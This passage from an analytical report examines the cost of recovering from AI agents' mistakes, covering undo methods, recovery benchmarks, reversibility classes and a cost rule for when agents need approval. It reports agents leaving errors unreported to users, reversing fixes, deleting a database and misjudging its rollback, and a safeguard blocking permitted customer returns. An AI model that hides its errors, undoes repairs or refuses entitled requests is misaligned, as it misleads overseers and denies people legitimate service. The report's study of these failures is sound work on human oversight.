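The $20 bill for controller A paid entirely for the operator's time. An agent that noticed its own mistake, found the cause and loaded the saved copy could have cut that bill to a few cents. If agents did this reliably, a manager would have good reason to let them change settings on controllers like A without asking. Software offers several ways to undo an action, but each has limits.

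### Undoing a wrong order

Suppose an agent handles orders for a furniture wholesaler that has 50 chairs of one model in stock. A customer asks for 4 chairs at $150 each, but the agent enters 40. It lowers the stock count to 10, charges her card $6,000 instead of $600, emails her a confirmation and tells the warehouse to ship the chairs. An employee notices three hours later.

The simplest remedy is to restore a saved state, in this case a copy of the order database made before the agent started. In the first minute, this would have corrected the stock count. Three hours later, a colleague has sold another 5 chairs, and restoring the copy would erase that sale, just as restoring a saved state on controller A would have erased the caretaker's change.

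An inverse action reverses one change and leaves the rest alone. Adding 40 to the current count of 5 gives 45, which keeps the colleague's sale. Writing back the recorded count of 50 would erase the sale, just as restoring the full copy would. Even the correct inverse can't reverse what people did because of the wrong number, such as turning away a buyer who wanted 12 chairs.

The payment, the email and the delivery are outside the database. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the "saga" pattern for jobs like this in 1987. A designer splits a long job into steps, *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, and pairs each with a compensating step, *C*₁ to *C*ₙ. If step *T*ⱼ fails, the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order, from *C*ⱼ₋₁ back to *C*₁. For example, if the customer's bank had declined the payment, the system would only have had to put the chairs back into stock. To undo the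 whole order, it has to run the compensating steps in the table from bottom to top.

| Step | Compensating step | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Take 40 chairs off the stock count | Add 40 | The buyer whom the colleague turned away |
| 2. Charge $6,000 | Refund $6,000 | The card company's fee, if it keeps it |
| 3. Email a confirmation | Email a correction | Whatever the customer did after reading the first email |
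| 4. Send the chairs | Fetch them back | The driver's time, the fuel and any damaged chairs |

The order matters because later steps depend on earlier ones. If the system added the 40 chairs to the stock count first, the wholesaler could sell chairs that were still on the van. Software can request the collection in step 4, but a person still has to drive the van.

### Two systems that build in recovery

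*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the saga pattern to groups of AI agents. In its main example, agents book flights, hotels and a train for a trip to Berlin and Cologne. The system stores the booking references, the cancellation deadlines and which bookings depend on which, so that it can cancel only the affected ones and plan again. The compensating step for a flight is to cancel it and pay any fees, so undoing a booking can cost money even when every step works.

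In one planning test of SagaLLM, a system that keeps a record of agents' past steps, an accident triples travel times to and from the airport while friends are on their way to a wedding. SagaLLM handled the change correctly. Without it, Claude 3.7 left one driving time unchanged and DeepSeek R1 sent a driver to an airport he had already reached, though OpenAI's o1 found a workable schedule. The results suggest that a reliable record of past steps helps an agent replan. The experiments involved no real bookings, so they don't show what happens when, for example, a hotel refuses a refund.

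A saga also starts only when something fails, and none of the wholesaler's four steps failed. The database, the card company and the mail server all accepted what the agent sent. Chang and Geng add independent checks of each step, but only a check against the customer's original request would have caught the extra 36 chairs.

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, present a system that repairs faults in cloud services without human help. One agent detects a fault, another diagnoses it, a third attempts a repair of up to 20 commands, and a fourth undoes the attempt if it makes things worse. To decide that, the system compares the severity of the fault before and after the attempt:

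severity = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × breaches of service agreements + *w*₃ × lost capacity

The weights *w*₁ to *w*₃ are positive numbers. If severity has risen or the service has crashed, the undo agent works backwards through a list of recorded changes and restores each earlier state. In one of the paper's examples, installing a faulty software version raises severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30, and the undo agent returns it to 15.

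Chen and colleagues prove that no attempt can leave severity above its starting level if only one agent changes the system at a time and every undo is exact. To meet the second condition, STRATUS blocks actions that have no undo and replaces some others, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. The first condition would be hard to meet at the wholesaler, where a colleague was selling chairs while the agent worked. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect undo remains difficult when an action affects something outside the system.

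The proof covers the state before and after each attempt, but not the time in between. While severity is at 30, customers may be unable to use the service, and undoing the attempt doesn't reverse that outage. The measure can also miss a mistake altogether, since an order for 40 chairs doesn't set off an alert.

### How often do agents correct themselves?

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for errors in 1,259 recordings of agents at work. In computer tasks such as editing documents and spreadsheets, the agents corrected 659 of 1,202 errors (55%) without outside help. In web tasks, they corrected 66 of 201 (33%). Half of the corrections in computer tasks took no more than two steps, but the longest took 78. The correction rate also varied by model, from 46% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 61% for Kimi K2.5 and 66% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

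Many of these errors were slips that left little to undo. In one example, an agent looking for a flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, noticed, and reopened the airline's site. Duan and colleagues also count an error as corrected if the agent finds another valid way forward. The 55% therefore doesn't measure the share of damage that agents reversed.

Correcting only some errors seemed to help little. Agents completed 60% of the tasks in which they corrected every error, 18% of those in which they corrected some, and 21% of those in which they corrected none. Task difficulty may explain part of the gap, because agents are more likely both to correct their errors and to finish when a task is easy.

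*SecondChance* is a harder test because every error in it has changed something that persists, such as a setting on the wrong phone line. The benchmark has 129 errors that agents made on their own. For each one, the researchers restored the situation just after the error and had up to 12 models continue from there. To recover completely, the agent had to correct the error, keep protected data intact and finish the task. In tasks with a simulated user, it also had to tell the user about the error.

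The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, recovered completely in 16% of cases without help and in 27% with a repair plan. Some of the errors had no known fix or could not be fixed at all. In cases where the researchers had shown that a fix existed, GPT-6.1-sol recovered completely 54% of the time with a plan, while six of the 12 models stayed below 10%. For most models, being told that there had been an error, or even which action was wrong, made almost no difference.

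Agents often finish a task without repairing the damage. In one set of tasks, 40 of the 84 successful runs left the original error in place, such as a duplicate payment. Without a plan, GPT-6.1-sol told the simulated user about the error in 74% of runs, but no other model did so in more than 6%. In a real company, a person would have to discover the unreported errors, so the costs of detection and diagnosis would remain.

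Some errors couldn't be repaired exactly, even right after the agent made them. One user asked an agent to add a company's shares to a watchlist, and the agent bought a share instead. It could cancel the order but not remove it from the order book, so the error counts as impossible to fix in the benchmark. Most customers would probably accept the cancellation, so the result depends heavily on whether recovery means restoration or also includes compensation. The researchers examined 30 recordings step by step. Exact repair became impossible at the wrong action itself in nine and remained possible to the end in 14. The researchers couldn't determine whether or when it became impossible in the other seven.

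### What an attempted recovery costs

When the models in *SecondChance* had a repair plan for an error with a known fix, GPT-6.1-sol needed 21 calls (requests to the model) per complete recovery, including calls in failed attempts. Gemma-4-31B needed 27, Qwen3-235B 391 and Llama-3.3-70B 415. Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.3-70B needed so many because most of their attempts failed, though each attempt was not much longer.

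Even 415 calls might cost only a few dollars. The larger expense is the person who has to check the result and clean up after a failure. If *a* is the cost of an attempt, *v* the cost of checking it, *h* the cost of recovery by hand and *p* the chance that the attempt succeeds, then:

expected cost = *a* + *v* + (1 − *p*)·*h*

Suppose an agent's attempt at recovery costs 20 cents, a check takes five minutes of staff time ($5), and recovery by hand costs $20, as it did for controller A. At a success rate of 54%, letting the agent try first costs $14.40 on average. At 16%, it costs $22, which is more than doing the work by hand. The break-even success rate is 26%.

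The agent has no chance of success with controller B, because B no longer accepts commands. At B's $1,570, an attempt would otherwise pay off even with a 1-in-300 chance of success.

The formula assumes that a failed attempt does no further harm and that a successful one lasts, but neither is certain. In phone and banking tasks, one small model, gpt-oss-20b, changed the affected item again in 26% of the runs in which it never corrected the error. Across all the task sets, agents with a repair plan corrected the error in 168 runs but later undid the correction in 18 of them.

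### Does a restored state behave like the original?

A computer can look exactly as it did before a mistake and still behave differently, for example because a hidden settings file has changed. To catch such differences, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) start their test in *Lost in Recovery* with a series of actions that completes a task every time they replay it. They stop partway, have a model lead the computer off course and ask an agent to return it to the stopping point. Then they replay the remaining actions. The recovery counts only if the screen matches the original and the replay still completes the task.

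Agents that were not told to go back rarely did so. EvoCUA-32B, the strongest openly available model in the test, succeeded less than 1% of the time on average, even though the target was only one step away. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did better but still failed often. Explicit instructions to return to a given state raised the success rate by about 18 percentage points on average.

This result is compatible with the 55% that Duan and colleagues report, because an agent can often finish a task without returning to an earlier state. At the wholesaler, an agent could correct the order to 4 chairs without restoring anything. Returning to the earlier state matters more when the mistake has left unwanted side effects, such as overwritten files.

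Bang and colleagues also let agents use recovery during whole tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6's completion rate rose from 70.3% to 71.8%, while EvoCUA-32B's fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. With only two runs per model, these differences could be due to chance. But the recordings show how a poor recovery can do harm. One agent assumed it had returned to an open font menu and carried on, although a terminal window was covering the screen.

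### What do people want from a recovery?

The cheapest recovery is not always the one people prefer. For *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, the researchers first asked 20 people with programming skills to compare recovery plans and explain their choices. From the answers, they drew eight qualities:

- how thoroughly the plan deals with the harm
- how well it targets the core problem
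- how likely it is to work
- how quickly someone can carry it out
- whether it prevents a recurrence
- whether it avoids new harm
- how well it keeps people informed
- whether it leaves choices to the user

In 1,130 comparisons of plans for invented incidents, people generally favoured fast, narrowly targeted plans over thorough ones. Communication and user choice mattered more in some settings, such as mental health support. The wholesaler's customer might likewise prefer one phone call over a quick refund and a string of automatic emails.

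Raters often disagreed about the same pair of plans. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.15, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers attribute the disagreement to differences in values, though vague descriptions or careless ratings could also lower the figure. A company therefore can't assume one recovery style will suit all its customers.

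The researchers used the comparisons to train a small model that picks the best of ten recovery plans. They tested it with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 50 tasks. In one, an agent has posted a file of sensitive employee data in a public chat channel. They estimate that people would prefer Claude's recovery with the small model to its recovery without it 67% of the time. This figure compares the two methods and doesn't measure how many recoveries succeeded. Even a good recovery from the chat mistake can't fully undo the exposure, because colleagues may remember what they read before the message was deleted.

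### What the tests leave out

All four studies took place in software, so repairs required no travel or parts, and the researchers could reload the test environment at any time. The studies therefore provide evidence about diagnosis and the repair itself, which together made up about a fifth of controller B's bill, but little evidence about travel, parts or downtime.

Most of the tests also don't require the agent to detect its mistake. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery*, the agent starts with the knowledge that it has caused harm, and Bang and colleagues give the explicitly instructed agent a picture of the state it should return to. The wholesaler's agent would have neither kind of help, because it believes the customer wants 40 chairs.

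An agent that misjudged an action may misjudge the repair for the same reason. For example, an agent that misread a customer's message may misread it again when it checks the order. Suppose it gets one order in a hundred wrong and its check misses one error in ten. If the check's mistakes were independent of the original ones, one order in a thousand would go out wrong. If the agent always repeats its misreading during the check, it catches none of the errors, and the figure stays at one in a hundred. Replit's agent similarly misjudged whether a rollback could restore the database it had deleted.

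### Can something else do the repair?

One reply is to give the repair to a separate agent or to a script that people have tested in advance. Chen and colleagues offer some support for this with STRATUS, whose undo agent mechanically reverses the recorded changes and makes no judgements. On two sets of cloud-repair problems, STRATUS succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as other leading agents, and they regard the ability to undo and retry as key to solving the complex ones. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3, so the result doesn't show how large the advantage would be with current models. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of reliability research, recommends designs that allow rollback of agents' actions, but it cites only STRATUS for that advice.

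A separate recovery agent may have the same blind spots as the agent that did the task if both run on the same model. In the whole-task tests by Bang and colleagues, the two agents had different instructions but the same underlying model.

*SecondChance* gives more direct evidence for repair by script. In one part of the study, the test software applied a known fix and then let the agent continue. This raised the share of completed tasks by 44 percentage points compared with no help. But in 20 of 180 runs the agent undid the fix at least once, and 17 of those runs ended with the error back. A company that repairs an agent's mistake by script may therefore need to stop the agent from changing the repaired item.

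Scripts can contain errors too. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) proposes first running each plan in an isolated copy of the system, where automatic tests check that its compensating steps have no side effects. Such a test could show the wholesaler that the script adds chairs back to the stock count while they are still on the van.

Someone also has to foresee the mistake and write the script. Suppose writing and testing one for controllers like A takes eight hours at $60 an hour, or $480. If the script always works and checking each result still costs $5, it saves $15 per mistake and pays for itself after 32 mistakes.

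## Do current autonomy policies count the cost of recovery?

When an agent can't undo its own mistake, people have to do the work, so it's better to plan for that work in the autonomy policy, before the agent acts. Whether a policy counts the cost of recovery depends on whether it mentions reversibility, distinguishes degrees of it, counts labour and travel to the machine, settles who pays, and accounts for how many failures people might have to handle at once.

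A quick way to test whether a policy counts recovery cost is to check whether it distinguishes between the two controllers, which cost $20 and $1,570 to put right.

### Roles and yes-or-no labels

Feng and colleagues define their five levels by the user's role and never mention reversibility. At the fourth level, the user signs off on "consequential actions" and can specify beforehand which ones need approval. At the fifth, the user can only watch and, in an emergency, switch the agent off. A building operator could protect controller B by putting it on the approval list, but nothing in the levels would prompt this. They also leave open how an agent itself should recognise a consequential action.

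Their proposed test of autonomy also leaves out the cost of recovery. An evaluator has the agent attempt a set of tasks alone, then adds human help in stages until the agent reaches a required success rate. The least help it needs to reach that rate determines its level. Suppose the required rate is 95% and an agent sets up 98 of 100 controllers correctly without help. It qualifies for the highest level whether the two failures cost $40 to repair, if both controllers are like A, or $3,140, if both are like B.

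The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to communicate with tools, lets developers label each tool by, among other things, whether it only reads data, can destroy anything or reaches outside a closed system. Waghmare and Sufi point out that the labels don't cover how to reverse an action, who has the authority to reverse it or what compensation would cost. The protocol also includes a warning not to trust labels from an untrusted source. Because the labels describe the tool and not the device, a tool that writes settings would have the same labels for controller A and controller B.

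Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* is a report by authors from companies, universities and civil society. Its summary bases the need for monitoring on three factors: the stakes of an action, its reversibility and the abilities the agent's design gives it. The summary defines reversibility as how easily someone can correct a failure, which suggests a scale, but it classes each example as either irreversible (payments, deletions and sent messages) or reversible (work in a test environment).

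Singapore's government has gone further than most in writing guidance for agents. The executive summary of the Infocomm Media Development Authority's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) lists reversibility among the factors that determine an agent's risk. It also recommends human approval at important checkpoints, "such as high-stakes or irreversible actions". According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the framework's risk factors also include a field's tolerance for error. A company could treat an expensive repair as a reason for low tolerance, but it would have to make that connection itself.

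IMDA describes one arrangement in which an agent needs approval only at critical steps, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount. That limit is based on the size of each payment, not the work of recovering it. With a limit of $1,000, an agent could send 500 wrong payments of $50 each without needing approval, and staff would have to recover all 500.

Anthropic has published data on how people use its coding agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. New users switched to approving everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them, and advises against rules that require approval of every action.

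Monitoring works well if the user can step in before the damage happens or easily repair it afterwards. Monitoring would not have saved controller B, which stopped responding after a single command. Anthropic scored the actions it sampled from customers' agents for risk, on a scale from 1 to 10, but did not score how much effort it would take to reverse them. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the actions, which Anthropic considers an upper bound.

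### Two policies that grade reversibility

Safin and Balta come closer to counting recovery cost, because they distinguish changes that are easy to undo from those that are hard to undo. They treat who authorises an action as a separate question, since a manager's signature doesn't make a payment easier to recover. They also propose "write staging", in which the agent writes a draft and a person or a later step makes it official, so that a change that would be hard to undo can be discarded while it is still a draft.

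Safin and Balta give no figure to separate actions that are easy to undo from those that are hard to undo, and one of their examples shows why that matters. A public body uses an agent to read incoming documents and email each one to the responsible department. They count the email as easy to undo, partly because the recipients can catch a misdirected document. At first an expert approved every email, but as the system became more accurate, its designers kept this step only for documents the system handled with low confidence.

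That decision was based on how often errors happened and didn't account for the consequences of each one. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 documents a month and misdirects 1% of them, and each recipient spends six minutes working out where the document should go. The departments then spend ten hours a month on recovery, which may be worthwhile. But if one of those documents is an appeal with a deadline, the consequences could be far worse. In either case, the recovery work falls to the departments rather than the team that runs the agent.

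In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) bases the autonomy of agents that write, defend and test software on five criteria: how serious an error's consequences would be, whether and how quickly someone can undo the action, how urgent it is, whether an independent check exists, and how much an attacker could influence it. He ranks reversibility as the most important because it "converts an error into a cost", but he doesn't ask how large that cost is.

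Ghanem allows full autonomy only when an action can be undone quickly and automatically, its consequences are minor, there is a reliable independent check, and exposure to attackers is low. If an action is slow or impossible to undo, a person must approve it, provided there is time for a proper review. For example, an agent needs approval to disconnect a live computer from the network unless automatic restoration exists and someone has tested it.

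This rule would allow more autonomy for a device with a tested automatic reset than for one without. But speed measures only elapsed time, so an undo that occupies one engineer for an hour counts the same as one that occupies ten engineers for an hour. Ghanem leaves the thresholds to the person accountable for the system. He also limits the scheme to software, which excludes Controller B, and argues that physical systems need separate treatment because their actions often can't be reversed.

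Some of his safeguards do limit how many failures can happen at once. An agent that blocks network traffic has a rate limit, and one that installs a software fix starts with a small group of machines.

### The Reversibility Classes study

Waghmare and Sufi offer the most detailed classification. They assign each action to one of five classes and suggest a policy for each.

| Class | What recovery involves | Suggested policy |
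|---|---|---|
| R0: no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside the agent | Act alone |
| R1: restorable | Writing back the recorded earlier state | Act, then notify |
| R2: compensable | A known further action that leads to an acceptable state at a limited, knowable cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3: hard to recover | A human, an outside process or unlimited effort; this class includes changes to access rights, availability and physical state | Ask every time |
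| R4: irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone |

R1 requires exact restoration, which has three conditions. A complete record of the earlier state must exist, whoever acted must already be able to restore that state without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Controller A met the first two conditions because it had a saved copy and a second connection. Controller B failed the second because a technician had to go up to the roof.

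Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools on 20 MCP servers, the programs that make tools available to agents. They put 333 tools in R0 and 115 in R4, so by their count more than half of the 203 tools that change something do so irreversibly. This is compatible with Anthropic's finding that only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, because Anthropic counted the actions agents took rather than the tools available to them. Nearly half of those actions were also in software engineering, where much of the work is editing files.

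Of the 536 tools, 481 had MCP labels that Waghmare and Sufi could compare with their own classes. When they translated the labels into classes, the result differed from their own class for 118 tools. The labels cannot express compensation, so none translated into R2. If a company required approval for tools classed R2 or higher, relying on the labels would let 20 tools run without the approval they need under the registry's classes, and would require approval for 41 that don't need it.

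The registry's ratings are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with AI help. To check them, Sufi reviewed 150 tools and rated 148. Of his ratings, 75 matched the registry's, 67 were higher and six were lower. For most of the tools, he approved AI-suggested ratings in batches, so the check does not show whether people rating independently would agree.

| Class in the registry | Tools rated | Matching ratings |
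|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 |

The overall match of 51% may understate the registry's consistency, because the sample contains a far larger share of the rare middle classes than the registry does. If the match rate for each class held across all 536 tools, about 74% would match. The pattern across classes is more troubling. At the two ends, 58 of 68 ratings matched, but in the middle only 17 of 80 did. A policy based on recovery cost depends most on the middle ratings, because those are the classes where recovery is possible but may be expensive.

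Experiments showed that recovery can depend heavily on circumstances. In the file tests, an agent edited a text file and the researchers tried three ways to undo the edit.

| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the whole saved copy | Restore only if nobody has edited since | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edited the file | Works | Works | Works |
| Someone edited another paragraph | Erases the later work | Leaves the file alone | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the later work |
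| Someone edited the same line | Erases the later work | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

Each result held for all four versions of the test file. When the software left the file alone, nothing was lost, but a person still had to sort out the agent's edit. In a similar database test, deleting a table that the agent had created returned the database to its exact starting state, but also erased a row that someone had since added to the table. The researchers made these edits one after another, so the tests don't show what happens when two people write at the same moment.

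### Why a class is not a cost

The classes describe the kind of recovery an action needs. The invented examples below show that they don't give its size.

| Mistake | Class | Cost of recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong settings on controller A | R1 | $20 |
| A large archive overwritten, with a saved copy that takes two days to load | R1 | Two days without the archive |
| A hotel room booked for the wrong night | R2 | $15 fee |
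| A conference hall booked for the wrong week | R2 | $9,000 fee |
| A controller that needs someone to press a button in the next room | R3 | $5 |
| Controller B | R3 | $1,570 |
| An email that gives a customer the wrong opening hours | R4 | $1 for a correction |

The conference hall costs more than controller B, although it is in a lower class. The email costs almost nothing but is in the highest class, R4, because Waghmare and Sufi treat any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible. R2 does require the cost to be limited and knowable, but a manager can't tell from the class what the limit is. R3 covers cases ranging from pressing a button in the next room to a repair that nobody can finish.

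The classes also apply to one call at a time. Suppose an agent asks to change the speed on 40 controllers like B, each on a different roof, and the operator approves all 40 requests. If the setting is wrong, the technician needs four hours to fix each controller, including driving. With one technician working 40 hours a week, the last tenants would wait four weeks for ventilation.

A formula for the cost does exist. *Revisable by Design* deals with users who change their minds while an agent is working, and defines the cost of adapting as:

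adaptation cost = cost of compensation + cost of abandoned work

Both terms are in abstract units. The theory holds for any costs that can be added up, so an engineer could enter labour-hours or dollars, but would have to find the numbers elsewhere.

### A search for the way back

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed class with a search. Before an agent makes a change, the software looks for a sequence of actions that would reverse it, using a handwritten list of which tools undo which others and a record of the current state. Each step in the sequence gets a score that depends on *w*, a number from just above 0 to 1 for how confident the list's writer is in that entry.

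| Kind of step | Score |
|---|---|
| Exact inverse | *w* |
| Inverse that works only under some condition | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Compensation | *w* × (1 − loss) |
| No way back, or an effect outside the system | 0 |

The loss is a fraction that represents, for example, a cancellation fee. The whole sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. The software blocks the change if it finds no complete sequence or if that score is below 0.80.

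Suppose a cancellation has a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.1. It scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.81, and the agent may go ahead. A recovery that takes ten such cancellations would cost the agent's owner ten fees instead of one, but it also scores 0.81 because the score depends only on the weakest step. The score therefore indicates whether recovery seems possible, but not how much it would cost.

Kang and colleagues tested the software on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecommunications company, using six models, most of them small. The average task score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. Four of the six models gained 0.11 to 0.18 on the airline tasks. On the shop tasks, the score of gpt-oss-120B, one of the larger models, fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

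The likely reason is that the software blocked requests customers were entitled to make. It blocked 150 attempts by gpt-oss-120B to return delivered items. It treats a return as irreversible, but the shop might need only a phone call and some postage to correct a mistaken one, while a refusal costs the customer a refund. The score doesn't include the amounts needed to compare these losses.

The tests also don't show that the search itself was useful. On the airline tasks, a version that blocked nearly every change gained 0.087 and the full version gained 0.080, a difference that chance could easily explain. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the task score doesn't measure how much harm the software prevented.

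### Simple classes or cost estimates?

Classes have advantages. Software can assign one instantly, and anyone can check the rule it followed. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier gave the expected result in all 738 checks of its rules. This shows only that the software follows the rules, not that the rules are right, but nobody could test a manager's guess about labour-hours even that way. Their classifier also errs on the side of caution by putting unknown tools in R4, whereas a manager without data might enter a recovery cost of zero.

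Classes are also harder to dispute than dollar estimates. Someone eager to automate a building could cut an estimate for controller B from $1,570 to $200 by assuming that a technician will already be on site and that the old controller will restart, but couldn't easily deny that somebody has to go up to the roof.

But classes can also depend on unstated judgements about recovery cost. Anthropic gives an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action, and Partnership on AI lists all sent communications as irreversible. Safin and Balta assign the public body's emails a low recovery cost. Much of the difference comes from who receives the message, since a colleague can forward a misdirected document but a customer may already have acted on a wrong message. Classifying an email therefore involves judging who would do the recovery work and how much of it there would be.

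Classes also don't necessarily reduce approvals. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 runs in which nobody had attacked the agent. Their software would have requested approval 1,904 times, slightly more than the 1,895 for a rule based on whether an action reads or writes data. Of the 770 runs that originally succeeded, only 119 would have gone through without a request. By default, the software requests approval in the same way for R2, R3 and R4, so a reviewer would see no difference between a $15 hotel fee and a trip to the roof.

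Cost estimates could put the expensive recoveries first, but few companies collect the data needed to make them. Rough estimates would still be useful. Even one that is three times too high or too low would distinguish controller A from controller B. It would not distinguish a $1,000 recovery from a $1,570 one, but a policy rarely needs that much precision.

A sensible policy would use both classes and estimates. Classes are good enough for clear cases, such as reading a file or publishing a secret, where the ratings mostly matched. Estimates are worth the effort in R1 to R3, where the ratings diverged and recovery costs vary most. The suggested policy for R2 already needs estimates, because a pre-approved budget is useless unless someone knows how much of it each recovery will use.

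### Does the claim of neglect hold?

The table puts the same questions to all nine policies, classifications and studies.

| | Mentions reversibility | Distinguishes degrees | Counts labour | Counts physical access | Settles who pays | Considers many failures at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| MCP labels | Indirectly, as "destructive" | No | No | No | No | No |
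| Partnership on AI, summary | Yes | Two groups | No | No | No | No |
| IMDA, executive summary | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Anthropic, usage study | Yes | Yes or no | No | No | No | No |
| Safin and Balta | Yes | Cheap or costly to undo | Not separately | No | No | No |
| Ghanem | Yes, ranked first | By speed | No | No, software only | No, but names who answers for errors | Partly, through rate limits and small first groups |
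| Waghmare and Sufi | Yes | Five classes | Only whether recovery needs a person | Only as a change of physical state | No | No |
| Kang and colleagues | Yes | Score from 0 to 1 | No | No | No | No |

The nine autonomy policies cover recovery cost only in part, so the claim that they neglect it is too broad. Seven mention reversibility, four treat it as more than a yes-or-no label, and Safin and Balta name rollback cost. But none of the nine counts the hours that recovery takes, the trip to the machine or who pays for the recovery, and only Ghanem's limits how many failures can accumulate. The claim does hold for the parts of the cost that made up most of controller B's bill.

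Two rows cover summaries, and the full documents may go into more detail. Several of the nine are specifically about reversibility, so the table probably overstates how widely policies recognise it. Most are proposals or guidance, not rules that a company enforces. The MCP labels and the approval setting in Anthropic's coding agent are in everyday use, but neither accounts for labour or travel. Companies may have internal rules that do.

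Requiring a person to approve an action does not ensure that anyone considers the cost of recovery. An operator who sees a request to change controller B may well remember that it is on the roof, but the operator may be new, or may not be the one who pays for the recovery. Even Ghanem's list of what a reviewer should see includes the evidence, its origin, the agent's uncertainty and the limits on what the agent may do, but not what a mistake would take to undo. In the 40% of sessions in which Anthropic's most experienced users approve everything automatically, nobody looks at the request.

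## How could recovery cost decide whether an agent acts alone?

If a person checks every action, the checks can cost more than the mistakes they prevent. If nobody checks anything, the company pays for every mistake in full. A rule for deciding which actions need a check could use four quantities:

- *p*: the chance that the action is wrong
- *R*: the expected recovery cost if it is wrong, from detection through to residual loss
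- *c*: the cost of reviewing the action
- *q*: the share of wrong actions that the reviewer catches

The rule below is a proposal, not established practice. When the agent acts alone, the company pays for all its mistakes. When the agent asks first, the company pays for the review and for the mistakes that the reviewer misses:

cost of acting alone = *p*·*R*

cost of asking first = *c* + (1 − *q*)·*p*·*R*

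Acting alone is cheaper if *q*·*p*·*R* is less than *c*, which means that the review costs more than the losses it prevents. Dividing both sides by *q*·*R* gives the rule. The agent should act alone only if:

*p* < *c*/(*q*·*R*)

This assumes that the action is worth taking, that a mistake costs nothing once the reviewer catches it, and that the reviewer never blocks a correct action.

Suppose the building operator from the earlier example looks after two more controllers, C and D. If the agent gets a setting wrong on controller C, the operator can restore it from a desk for $25. Controller D runs the cooling in a cinema across town. A mistake there would cost $600 for two technicians working four hours at $75 an hour each, $200 for travel and $1,700 in lost ticket sales. The agent gets 2% of settings wrong. A review takes ten minutes, costs $10 and catches 80% of the wrong settings.

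| | Controller C | Controller D |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery cost (*R*) | $25 | $2,500 |
| Threshold for *p* | 50% | 0.5% |
| Average cost of acting alone | $0.50 | $50 |
| Average cost of asking first | $10.10 | $20 |
| Decision | Act alone | Ask |

The agent is equally reliable on C and D, but a review wastes nearly $10 on C and saves $30 on D. By the same calculation, the thresholds would be 62.5% for controller A and 0.8% for controller B. At a 2% error rate, the agent should ask before doing anything that would cost more than $625 to undo.

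*Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives almost the same rule for language models that either carry out a decision or pass it to a person. In that version the person is always right, so *q* is 1, and the model should act only if its confidence exceeds 1 − *c*/*R*. For controller D, the threshold would be 99.6% instead of 99.5%.

Real reviewers can be much worse than either figure. If the operator caught only 10% of the wrong settings, the threshold for D would rise to 4%, and the agent would act alone under the rule. The action would be no safer, but a $10 review would prevent only $5 of losses. Before accepting that result, the operator should improve the review or keep the agent away from D.

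*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent go ahead without asking. In 31, the permission request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that permission requests should show how recoverable an action is. For controller D, the request could state that a mistake would take two technicians to fix and would close the cinema.

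Ghanem proposes measuring *q* by slipping known errors in among the real requests. If the operator stops 16 of 20, *q* is about 0.8. He also warns that approving actions one by one at high volume lowers the catch rate. The rule could help by reducing the number of requests. If an agent makes 100 changes a day, 95 on devices like C and five on devices like D, the operator has five requests to read.

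### Why the ratio stays out of the rule

The rule leaves out the cost of carrying out the action because the company pays it whether or not the agent asks first. The ratio of the cost of undoing an action to the cost of doing it therefore doesn't affect the decision, but it helps show where other policies go wrong. The table compares the rule with a $100 spending limit, using the same figures for *p*, *c* and *q*.

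| Action | Cost of doing it | Cost of undoing it | Ratio | Spending limit | Recovery rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a controller on the operator's screen | $0.001 | $1 | 1,000 | Act alone | Act alone |
| Change the settings of controller D | $0.001 | $2,500 | 2,500,000 | Act alone | Ask |
| Order filters that the shop takes back for a fee | $400 | $15 | 0.04 | Ask | Act alone |
| Order made-to-measure sensors that nobody takes back | $900 | $900 | 1 | Ask | Ask |

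The spending limit fails in the second and third rows, where the two costs are far apart and lie on opposite sides of the limits. A policy based on the ratio of the two costs would also fail, because it would send the renaming to a reviewer before the $900 order. Limits on task length have the same weakness as limits on price. The command to D takes a second, whereas an agent can spend two hours drafting a manual that its owner can discard at no cost.

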